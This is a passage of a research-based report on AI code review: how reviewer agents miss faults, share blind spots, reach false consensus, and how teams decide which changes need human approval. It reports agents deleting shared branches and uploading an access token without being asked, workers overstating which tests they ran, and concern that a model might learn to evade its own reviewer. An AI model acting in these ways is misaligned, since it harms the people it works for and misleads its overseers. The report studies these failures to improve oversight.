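Claude Opus 5 did best and identified 75%.

The same pattern appears with security flaws. *Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 265 changes that had introduced vulnerabilities into software such as Firefox and OpenSSL. In 68% of the cases where a reviewer missed the vulnerability, it reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but gave the wrong explanation. That report might still have been enough to block the change, but a fixer that followed the explanation could have repaired something else and left the flaw in place.

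One of these flaws was in Wasmtime, which runs WebAssembly programs. After the change, the code was meant to use a new numbering for its tables, but an existing function still passed the old numbers, so Wasmtime could use the wrong table. The diff didn't include that function, so a reviewer had to look for other code that relied on the old numbering. A general warning that a number might be out of range didn't count as finding the flaw.

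Yang, He and colleagues found that models had 2.6 times higher odds of finding a bug when it was visible in the diff, after adjusting for factors such as the size of the change. In open-source projects, 46% of the bugs were visible in the diff, compared with only 23% in two large company projects, where the detection rate was up to 25.5% lower. Visibility explained about a fifth of this gap in detection. Much of the rest may be because the models lacked knowledge of the project.

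Text inside the change can also mislead a reviewer. In one change to Selenium, a tool for controlling web browsers, a code comment and the pull request's description both stated what a condition was supposed to do. The code did something else, but every model endorsed it. In a change to the search engine Elasticsearch, Claude Opus 5 treated the faulty line as correct and checked other parts of the file against it.

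Some reviewers miss faults because their instructions discourage them from reporting much. The standard prompt in this study asked for important findings only. When the researchers asked for a comprehensive list, ranked by severity, the share of bugs among GPT-5.6 Sol's top five findings rose by 5.3 percentage points at similar cost. Claude Opus 5 gained almost nothing, perhaps because it already reported about twice as many findings. In the vulnerability study, the model found 8.3 points fewer flaws with OpenAI's Codex Security plugin than without it, mostly because it more often reported nothing when using the plugin.

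### Checks that were never run

A worker may report that it ran the tests when it ran only some of them (two of six, in Quilt's example). A reviewer that accepts this report as evidence can approve work that wasn't fully tested. Reviewers may also overstate their own checks, but nobody seems to have measured how often.

Records of reviewers' actions are more informative than the reviewers' reports. In a study by Yang, He and colleagues, reviewer agents spent 75% of their steps reading and searching and only 8% running code. Claude Opus 5 ran code more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, which helped it find a few bugs that other models missed. In one case, it ran a video downloader on nine archived web pages and found that the downloader could identify the livestream on only two.

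A harness can require a reviewer to run tests, but the tests also have to distinguish correct work from faulty work. Cuadron and Gupta's reviewers ran their own tests in 94% to 98% of reviews, and counting only those reviews changed no error rate by more than two percentage points. Given a pair of implementations, one correct and one wrong, the reviewers' tests passed the correct one and failed the wrong one in only 2% to 13% of cases, depending on the model.

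This seems to conflict with the gains Zhang and colleagues measured, but their reviewers had detailed instructions for testing the work. They reviewed different tasks, too, so the instructions may not explain the whole difference. A reviewer can also catch enough faults to raise average accuracy even if it misses most of the difficult ones.

### Why a second reviewer can miss the same faults

Suppose two reviewers each miss 20% of faults, and the harness stops the work if either one objects. If their misses are independent, 4% of faults (0.2 × 0.2) get past both. If they always miss the same faults, the second reviewer catches nothing new, and 20% still get through.

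Real reviewers fall somewhere between these extremes. If *m* is the share of faults that each reviewer misses and *ρ* is the correlation between their misses, then

$$\text{share that both miss} = m^2 + \rho\,m(1-m)$$

| Correlation | Faults that both miss, out of 100 | Faults that only the second finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 16 |
| 0.39 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 20 | 0 |

The middle value comes from Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. For *k* judges, the number of independent votes that would carry as much information is

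$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

Nine judges whose errors have a correlation of 0.39 are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Adding more judges can't raise that number above 1/0.39, or about 2.6, if the correlation stays the same. All nine judges were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. A majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge.

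Most of these models were from 2025, and the task wasn't code review. Some items were ambiguous enough that people also disagreed about them, though Kohli found that difficulty, measured by that disagreement, explained little of the panel's shortfall. The 10% in the table is therefore an illustration, not an estimate for two code reviewers.

Current models share blind spots when they review code. In the vulnerability study, the best model missed 58 of the 265 flaws. The other seven together found 35 of these and missed 23. Three of the seven each found about three quarters of all flaws, so if misses were independent, those three together would be expected to miss fewer than one of the 58.

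*PROBE* (2026) measured the overlap between the ordinary bugs that different models find. GPT-5.6 Luna reviewed the same code nine times. Another model found 87% of the bugs that Luna had found every time but only 5% of those Luna had never found. If the other model's successes had been spread at random within each category of bug, both figures would have been between 12% and 17%. Luna's runs also agreed with each other far more than with the human reference list.

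Reviewers can share blind spots because of how their models were trained, but also because some faults are hard for any reviewer to catch. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models from the same developer and between individually more accurate models. Choosing a reviewer from a different model family should therefore help, but perhaps less as all models improve. Using a different kind of judge may not be enough either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that both tended to make mistakes in the same places.

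Yang, He and colleagues tried combining reviews. GPT-5.6 Sol alone put 57.3% of the known bugs in its top five findings. The figure was 60.8% when an agent merged three reviews by copies of Sol, and 59.8% when it merged reviews by three different models. Using different models gave no advantage over using copies of Sol in this test, though only five findings in the merged list counted, so a bug found by only one model could still be left out.

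### Agreement without evidence

Reviewers that talk to each other can also drop a correct finding. *Adversarial Review* (Qiu and Gill, 2026) studied a system with three roles, all filled by Claude Sonnet 4.5. A coder writes the program, a reviewer lists its faults, and a critic checks the review. The reviewer and critic exchange comments for up to five rounds, and the coder edits the program only after they agree. If the reviewer and critic immediately agree that there are no faults, the harness accepts the program.

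This system solved 87% of 105 LiveCodeBench problems, compared with 77% for the coder alone, 77% with one reviewer and 75% with two independent reviewers. A five-agent system whose reviewers didn't talk to each other solved 82%. But when Qiu and Gill tested only the reviewing part, on 100 real pull requests, the reviewer and critic together did worse than a single reviewer. Their F1 score, based on how well their comments matched those of human reviewers, was 0.457, compared with 0.495 for the single reviewer.

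In one of these reviews, the reviewer approved the change, but the critic pointed out a real bug. The reviewer replied confidently without citing any code, the critic gave in, and the final review left out the bug. Qiu and Gill call it false consensus when agents agree without enough evidence. To a developer who sees only the final review, two agents appear to have checked the work and found nothing wrong. In another review, the critic accepted the reviewer's guesses and added one of its own, so false consensus can also produce wrong findings.

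Qiu and Gill then changed the instructions but kept the same agents. The critic now had to choose one of three responses:

- agree with the review;
- disagree and cite code that contradicts a finding;
- raise a concern without such code.

When the critic raised a concern, the reviewer could no longer just reply confidently and had to cite code that confirmed the problem or ruled it out. The F1 score rose to 0.533, the highest of the methods tested.

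The gain may be smaller on other projects, because Qiu and Gill tested the new rule on the same 100 pull requests in which they found the failures. F1 could have risen because the critic stopped abandoning real bugs or because the agents dropped more unsupported comments, and only the first would reduce false acceptances.

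## Which decisions should be left to people?

After a review, somebody has to decide which findings to act on. A fixer that acts on all of them will damage some correct work, but a person who checks each one may spend longer than the worker spent on the task. Triage reduces the time a person spends checking if the steps that take the least effort come first.

Suppose several reviewers have read the code for the online shop's discount codes. The harness can sort their findings in four steps:

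1. Drop findings without evidence. "The discount logic is wrong" doesn't name an order that would get the wrong price. The reviewer gets one chance to supply an example, and without one the finding goes no further.
2. Merge duplicates. If three reviewers report in different words that the shop accepts expired codes, the developer should see one finding with the clearest example.
3. Let agents settle what a test can decide. If a reviewer claims that an order of exactly $50 gets no discount, an agent can place that order in a test copy of the shop.
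4. Send people what remains, which is mostly disputes about intent, risk and actions that nobody can undo.

Dropping findings without evidence will lose a few real faults, because a reviewer may notice a real problem that it can't demonstrate. Merging findings also needs care, because when three copies of one model report the same problem, their agreement adds little evidence. Copies tend to make the same mistakes, so a problem that only one reviewer reports may be just as real.

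Agents can settle more disputes if they have good tests. *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification* (Osmani, 2026) recommends three kinds. An end-to-end test runs the whole program as a user would. A property test checks that a rule holds for many inputs, for example that no discount makes a price negative. A differential test gives two versions of a program the same inputs and compares the results. Somebody still has to decide what the program should do, because these tests only show how it behaves.

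| Dispute | Example | What a test leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Should a code also reduce goods that are already on sale? | Both versions run, and the request doesn't say which one the owner wants |
| Risk | Should a change to refunds go live the day before a big sale? | How large a loss the owner would accept if the change fails |
| Irreversible action | Should the agent delete all expired codes from the database? | Whether anybody will need the old records |

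Anthropic's *ai in the pr review loop*, a guide for development teams, divides the work similarly. Agents run the same review passes on every pull request, and people judge whether the change achieves the plan's purpose and whether the risk is acceptable.

People should decide whether to take irreversible actions, because agents do take them without being asked. Anthropic keeps an internal log of such incidents, in which one agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of shared code, another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and a third tried to change the structure of a live database. A person can also make this kind of decision in advance by naming the action in the request.

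### When is a finding worth raising?

OpenAI designed its deployed code reviewer, the successor to CriticGPT, to favour precision over recall. Trębacz and colleagues (2025) argue that people bypass a slow or noisy check, which then protects nobody. They therefore accepted somewhat lower recall in return for comments that developers would trust. Many apparent problems are false alarms or misreadings of what the developer wanted, and even a correct comment can waste time, as in their example of a typo in a code comment in someone's personal research notebook.

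The reviewer should raise a finding only if the expected benefit is larger than the expected cost:

$$P(\text{correct}) \times C_{\text{saved}} - C_{\text{verification}} - P(\text{incorrect}) \times C_{\text{false alarm}}$$

The developer has to verify a finding whether it is right or wrong. A false alarm causes further trouble, such as an interruption or an unnecessary change. Suppose verification takes 5 minutes and a false alarm wastes another 10. The two findings below are invented.

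| | Likely and serious | Unlikely and minor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the finding is correct | 80% | 10% |
| Time saved if it is | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Expected saving | 48 | 1 |
| Verification | −5 | −5 |
| Expected cost of a false alarm | −2 | −9 |
| Value of raising it | 41 minutes | −13 minutes |

The rule also gives the lowest probability at which a finding is worth raising. If *S* is the saving, *V* the verification cost and *F* the cost of a false alarm, that probability is

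$$p = \frac{V + F}{S + F}$$

With the same costs, a finding that would save 10 minutes has to be at least 75% likely to be correct to be worth raising. One that would save an hour needs only 21%, and one that would save ten hours needs 2.5%. A reviewer that reports everything above a fixed level of confidence will therefore raise too many trivial findings or withhold too many serious ones. Checking by agents also lowers the required probability. If an agent has already prepared a failing example and the developer needs only one minute to confirm it, a finding that would save an hour is worth raising at 16%.

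In practice, the estimates are the weak point. A reviewer may overstate its confidence, and its findings are less likely to be correct as faulty work becomes rarer. OpenAI's post doesn't give values for the costs, which differ between a prototype and a payment system. Trębacz and colleagues let developers adjust the balance through written instructions, from reporting only the most critical and certain problems to reporting as many as possible.

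### What the reviewer can open and run

A reviewer with better information can improve precision without giving up recall. Most earlier code reviewers received only the diff and perhaps a little of the surrounding code. This is fastest, but the reviewer can't see how a change affects the rest of the project. When OpenAI gave GPT-5 access to a project's whole repository and let it run code, the model caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

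People judged reviews of recent changes to popular open-source projects. With only the diff and a default prompt, GPT-5 found many important problems but also produced many false alarms. Because OpenAI added repository access and code execution together, the comparison can't separate their effects.

The result seems to contradict *SWE-PRBench*, where models did worse when given extra material about the surrounding code. One difference is that OpenAI's reviewer could search for the file it needed, while the benchmark put the material in the prompt even if it was irrelevant.

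### A checker for training and a reviewer for people

OpenAI also uses automatic checks to train models that write code. Trębacz and colleagues argue that the checker used in training should be a separate system from the reviewer whose comments developers read. The training checker should catch as many mistakes as possible, even if it raises some false alarms. It can also be given extra information about the task, so it doesn't need to guess what a developer meant. A deployed reviewer has to work with incomplete specifications and changing conventions, and developers stop using it if it persists with a wrong guess.

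The rule for raising findings gives the same answer. In training, no developer spends five minutes verifying a finding. If a false alarm counts as one minute lost instead of ten, a finding that would save 10 minutes is worth reporting when it is 9% likely to be correct, compared with 75% when a person has to read it.

Using the training checker for both jobs could also make the code worse. A model that learns to pass an oversensitive checker may write overcautious or stilted code, which is harder to review. OpenAI's writer and reviewer are the same underlying model with different tasks, so the company watches for signs that the model is learning to avoid its own checks. It has no direct measure of this, so it compares how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in code written by Codex and in code written by people.

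### What it means when authors act on a comment

At OpenAI, authors changed their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer commented on 36% of the pull requests that Codex wrote entirely by itself. Of those comments, 46% led to a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests by people. More than 80% of users' reactions to comments were positive.

A change after a comment doesn't prove the comment was right. An author may accept a doubtful suggestion because it looks harmless and accepting it is quicker than arguing. Codex often makes the change, and Wynter found that agents that receive comments tend to edit even correct code. An ignored comment may also be right but too minor to bother with. Two sets of comments can therefore be acted on at the same rate but differ greatly in precision, as two invented sets of 100 comments show.

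| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct comments | 50 | 80 |
| Correct comments that authors acted on | 48 | 45 |
| Wrong comments that authors acted on | 5 | 8 |
| Share of comments acted on | 53% | 53% |
| Precision | 50% | 80% |

The gap between 46% and 53% is just as hard to interpret. The reviewer may raise more false alarms about Codex's code, or people may care less about code they didn't write. Trębacz and colleagues conclude that the reviewer remains similarly effective on code written by Codex and by people.

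A separate test measured how many known bugs the reviewer still found when it could use less computation. Even a small budget was enough to find a large share of them. But the results give some reason for concern, because the reviewer did consistently better on code written by people than on code written by Codex, and its performance on Codex's code fell faster as the budget shrank. The test included only bugs that people had already confirmed, so it can't show whether a larger budget would uncover new ones.

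A count of faults that appear after merging would be better evidence than a count of comments acted on. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests now need bug fixes, but give no figure.

### Matching human approval to risk

At OpenAI, the reviewer's rule determines which comments people see. The Claude Code team, whose agents write about 90% of its code, also uses software to decide which changes need a person at all (Wang, 2026, *How the Claude Code team does code review*).

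Before a pull request is opened, Claude runs the tests and a second agent reviews the diff in a fresh context. Once it is open, several agents look for bugs in parallel, others vote on each finding, and the harness ranks the surviving findings by severity. A separate review covers security, and an unresolved finding from either review blocks the merge. A classifier then reads the change and decides whether zero, one or two people must approve it. After the merge, Anthropic's staff use the new version before the public does, and the team can quickly switch off a new feature if it causes trouble.

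Some parts of the code always need a person's approval, and an agent's approval never counts as a substitute. According to *Claude Reviewing Claude* (paddo, 2026), these parts include billing, the program that installs updates, and the files that control the automatic checks. A fault in them could take customers' money, reach every user at once, or disable the safeguards themselves.

The team wants most pull requests to merge with at most one person involved, who may be the author. It tracks how many people approve each change, how much they comment and how long changes wait for them. It also tracks reverts and incidents, because repairing failures could use up the time saved on review.

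Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code*, published in March 2026, reports that the share of the company's pull requests with substantive review comments had risen from 16% to 54%, but the review product it describes leaves approval to people. By October, the Claude Code team's classifier could decide that a change needed no human approval.

The team has also brought people in because of long exchanges between agents. InfoQ's *Anthropic Says Nobody Needs a Mental Model of Claude Code* (2026) reports that one pull request went through more than 50 rounds of review overnight, and that a reviewer spent most of its effort on code that predated the change. According to paddo, the reviewer now stops after three rounds and asks the author to rethink the change. This makes sense for triage because a dispute that is unresolved after three rounds is probably about the design, and another small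 fix won't settle it.

The team also tests the reviewer by turning each past incident into a test case. The team adopts a change to the reviewer's prompts, tools or model only if the change raises the reviewer's score on these cases.

paddo's main objection is that every reviewer in the process is Claude. In paddo's own records from late September and October 2026, a second model reviewed a change that Claude had already reviewed 51 times. In 29 of these reviews, it found a serious bug, such as a refund that the program counted twice after a payment timed out. About a quarter of the second models' findings were wrong, so paddo has Claude check each one against the code.

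These figures probably overstate what a second model adds. The 51 reviews covered few separate changes. The serious bugs came from only about ten changes, and one large pull request accounts for 12 of the 29 reviews. Some code changed between the two reviews, so Claude never saw a few of the bugs. paddo also had Claude decide which bugs were real.

### Filtering findings at GitHub

GitHub uses more computation to sort findings before a developer reads them. Pogorelec (2026) describes three levels of review in *GitHub Copilot brings multiple AI reviewers to the same code change*.

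| | Lite | Balanced | Max |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 4 | 3 | 8, from three models |
| Filter | Vote | Another AI reviewer checks the findings | Another AI reviewer checks and combines the findings |
| Estimated share of issues caught | 57% | 61% | 67% |
| Findings per review | Just over 1 | Just over 1 | About 2 |
| Median time | About 4 minutes | About 4 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Median cost | $0.19 | $1.18 | $7.90 |

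Lite groups reports of the same problem and publishes a comment if enough reviewers agree, so it can leave out a real bug that only one of them noticed. The other two levels add a reviewer that looks for evidence instead. In one case, a reviewer warned that an app could crash when a product was missing. The extra reviewer could check a second file, where existing code dealt with that case, so Copilot had grounds for leaving the warning out.

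Balanced had the highest precision, with 75% of its comments pointing to real issues. Max found more issues but with lower precision, the same trade-off that OpenAI faced. The code may also have differed between levels, because GitHub tested Max on 30,000 reviews at GitHub and Microsoft, and the others on 1.4 million pull requests that included outside projects.

If 100 changes each contained one issue and each review cost the median amount, Balanced would catch 61 issues for $118 and Max would catch 67 for $790. Catching each of the six additional issues would cost $112. That is cheap for a fault in a payment system but expensive for one on a help page, so choosing a level means deciding how much risk to accept. GitHub intends Lite for checks during development and Max for a last look before merging.

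### How OpenHands scores its reviewer

OpenHands, which makes an open-source coding agent, has a bot that ends every review with a verdict and a rating of low, medium or high risk. High-risk pull requests go to a person. Wang and Smith (2026), in *The Verification Stack*, measured the bot over six months and more than 1,000 reviews. Its precision rose and came close to that of human reviewers, but the measures have unusual definitions:

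- Precision is the share of the bot's suggestions that developers incorporated into the final code. A pull request on which the bot made no suggestions counts as perfect.
- Recall is the bot's share of all incorporated suggestions, whether they came from the bot or from people.

Suppose the bot makes ten suggestions and developers incorporate six of them, along with four from human reviewers. The bot's precision and recall are both 60%. A serious bug that everybody overlooked would not change either number. If the human reviewers stopped commenting, the bot's recall would rise to 100%, and a team tracking recall could wrongly conclude that the bot had improved.

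The comparison with human reviewers has a similar weakness. In 85% of cases, people reviewed the code after the bot had commented, so they were looking for any remaining problems. A language model also extracted the suggestions and judged whether the final code reflected them. The mean time to merge fell by 58% after OpenHands introduced the bot, but that only measures speed.

### The load on reviewers

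At many companies, people still do most of the reviewing, and coding agents have given them more to read. Chen and Stratton (2026) measured this in a working paper, *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*. They used records from Jellyfish, a company that analyses engineering teams' activity, to compare firms before and after they adopted coding agents. Because firms adopted the agents at different times, those still without them served as a control.

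The paper is the source of reports that review time rose by 49%. Cross (2026), in *SonarQube Cuts PR Review Load Slowed by AI Agents*, gives that figure for the time from opening a pull request to merging it. Cross also reports increases of 30% in code and 23% in pull requests. These match the paper's August version, so the 49% is probably out of date. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the later version of November 14, which covers about 720,000 engineers at 655 firms.

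| After a firm adopts coding agents | Change |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | +44% |
| Pull requests | +35.7% |
| Time from submission to approval | +56.1% |
| Comments per change | +38.6% |
| Resolved issues (finished pieces of work) | +13.7%, borderline significance |

Most of the additional code therefore doesn't become finished work at the same rate. Part of the extra time is spent waiting, but people also do more review work. Chen and Stratton estimate that review labour rose by 43.4% while coding labour fell by 22.7%. AI reviewers haven't removed the bottleneck, even though 79.1% of the firms had adopted them.

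Firms can't easily add reviewers either. In 82.8% of reviews, the reviewer already knew the code, compared with the 17.2% expected if firms had picked reviewers at random. Someone new to a project can run its tests but may not know why a function returns an empty list.

The pressure to shorten reviews will probably grow. In Chen and Stratton's model, software output rises by 57.8% by 2031 if review continues at its current pace, and by 341.4% if it speeds up as much as coding. Some managers already set targets for output. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) is a study of a software company whose chief technology officer set out in June 2025 to double the number of merged pull requests. Woodruff warns that a team can meet such a target by making changes easier to review or by approving them with less scrutiny, and both look the same on a chart of approval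 times.

In security work, people can spend longer checking agents' findings than the agents spent producing them. Pogorelec reports on a study by Forescout, a security company, in which automated analysis of networking software took about 10 hours and validation took about 80 more. Researchers confirmed 99 vulnerabilities among 312 candidates, or about 15 minutes of validation per candidate and 48 minutes per confirmed flaw.

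### Should people read every change?

One position is that a person should read every change before it goes live. A person who knows the project can recognise a deliberate choice that nobody wrote down, which an AI reviewer with a fresh context can't do. AI reviewers also miss many of the faults that get past a capable worker's own tests, and a second AI reviewer often misses the same ones.

The Harvard data give this position some support. As the amount of code grew, firms reviewed it more slowly and thoroughly, and bug reports per developer didn't change significantly. Woodruff concludes that human reviewers are holding back faulty code. This is plausible, but most of the firms had AI reviewers too, and the paper has no data on outages. Firms that pay for an analysis of their engineering may also be more careful than others.

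Reading code also maintains people's ability to judge it. According to Wang, code review serves both to find faults and to give the team a shared understanding of the code. If people read only the exceptions, they may gradually lose the knowledge they need to judge them.

The opposing position is that people should read only the changes where their judgement adds something. One argument for this is the volume of changes. In Anthropic's main code repository, which is separate from Claude Code's, daily changes rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September. If people had to read every change, they would probably approve some without reading them.

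People who approve one request after another miss dangerous ones. In a test that Anthropic reported, 1,053 professional testers unknowingly received a dangerous command to approve. Only 143 of them (13.6%) blocked it, while a classifier blocked it in 937 cases (89%). Approving a command takes less thought than reviewing a change to a program, and the result doesn't show how often the classifier blocked harmless commands. Still, it suggests that a click on "approve" is not good evidence that somebody checked.

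Reviews may be getting more superficial for reasons other than coding agents. Awan (2026), in *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, followed 669 developers in 103 software projects before and after coding agents arrived. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but the same happened in projects without agents. Chen and Stratton found the opposite at firms, so how carefully people review probably depends on where they work.

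The Claude Code team's results are the best case for having people read only exceptions. Between June and September 2026, its merged pull requests more than doubled while the share it had to revert fell by more than 40%. The total number of reverts may still have risen, since twice as many pull requests with a 40% lower revert rate would mean 20% more reverts. Models, tests and reviewers may all have improved during those months, so the figures don't show what fewer human reviews contributed. At Meta, changes that authors approved themselves after ARCTIC's checks had a higher revert rate than ordinary changes.

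Many projects have already stopped requiring a second person to review agents' code. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* examined 230 agent pull requests merged in May and June 2026, and 44.3% had no human reviewer on record. The share with a recorded human reviewer ranged from 33.3% for Claude Code to 87.5% for Cursor. Some of the people who started these agents may have read the code without leaving a review.

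When a project has strong tests, a written record of what was intended and a quick way to undo a change, the evidence supports having people read only the changes that reviewer agents flag. The evidence is much weaker for projects that lack any of these, and for changes that could lose data or money before anyone notices. In those cases, a person who knows the code should read the change even if every reviewer agent has approved it.

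Whether people can read only the exceptions also depends on how reliable a clean review is. Trębacz and colleagues call overreliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee. How wrong that would be depends on the faults in the work. Suppose 10% of the work is faulty before review.

| Error rates from | Faulty work among what passes |
|---|---|
| Farrag's reviewers, short programs | 0.1% |
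| Claude Opus 5.5, faults that had survived the workers' own checks | 8.5% |

In the lower row, the reviewer accepts 77% of the faulty work and rejects 7.8% of the correct work, so its approval hardly changes the odds that the work is correct. A team can't tell from the reviews alone which row applies to its own code.

A team can estimate how often serious faults get through by having people read a random sample of the changes that passed without human approval. If they read 300 and find no serious fault, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of such changes contain a serious fault that these readers would have noticed.
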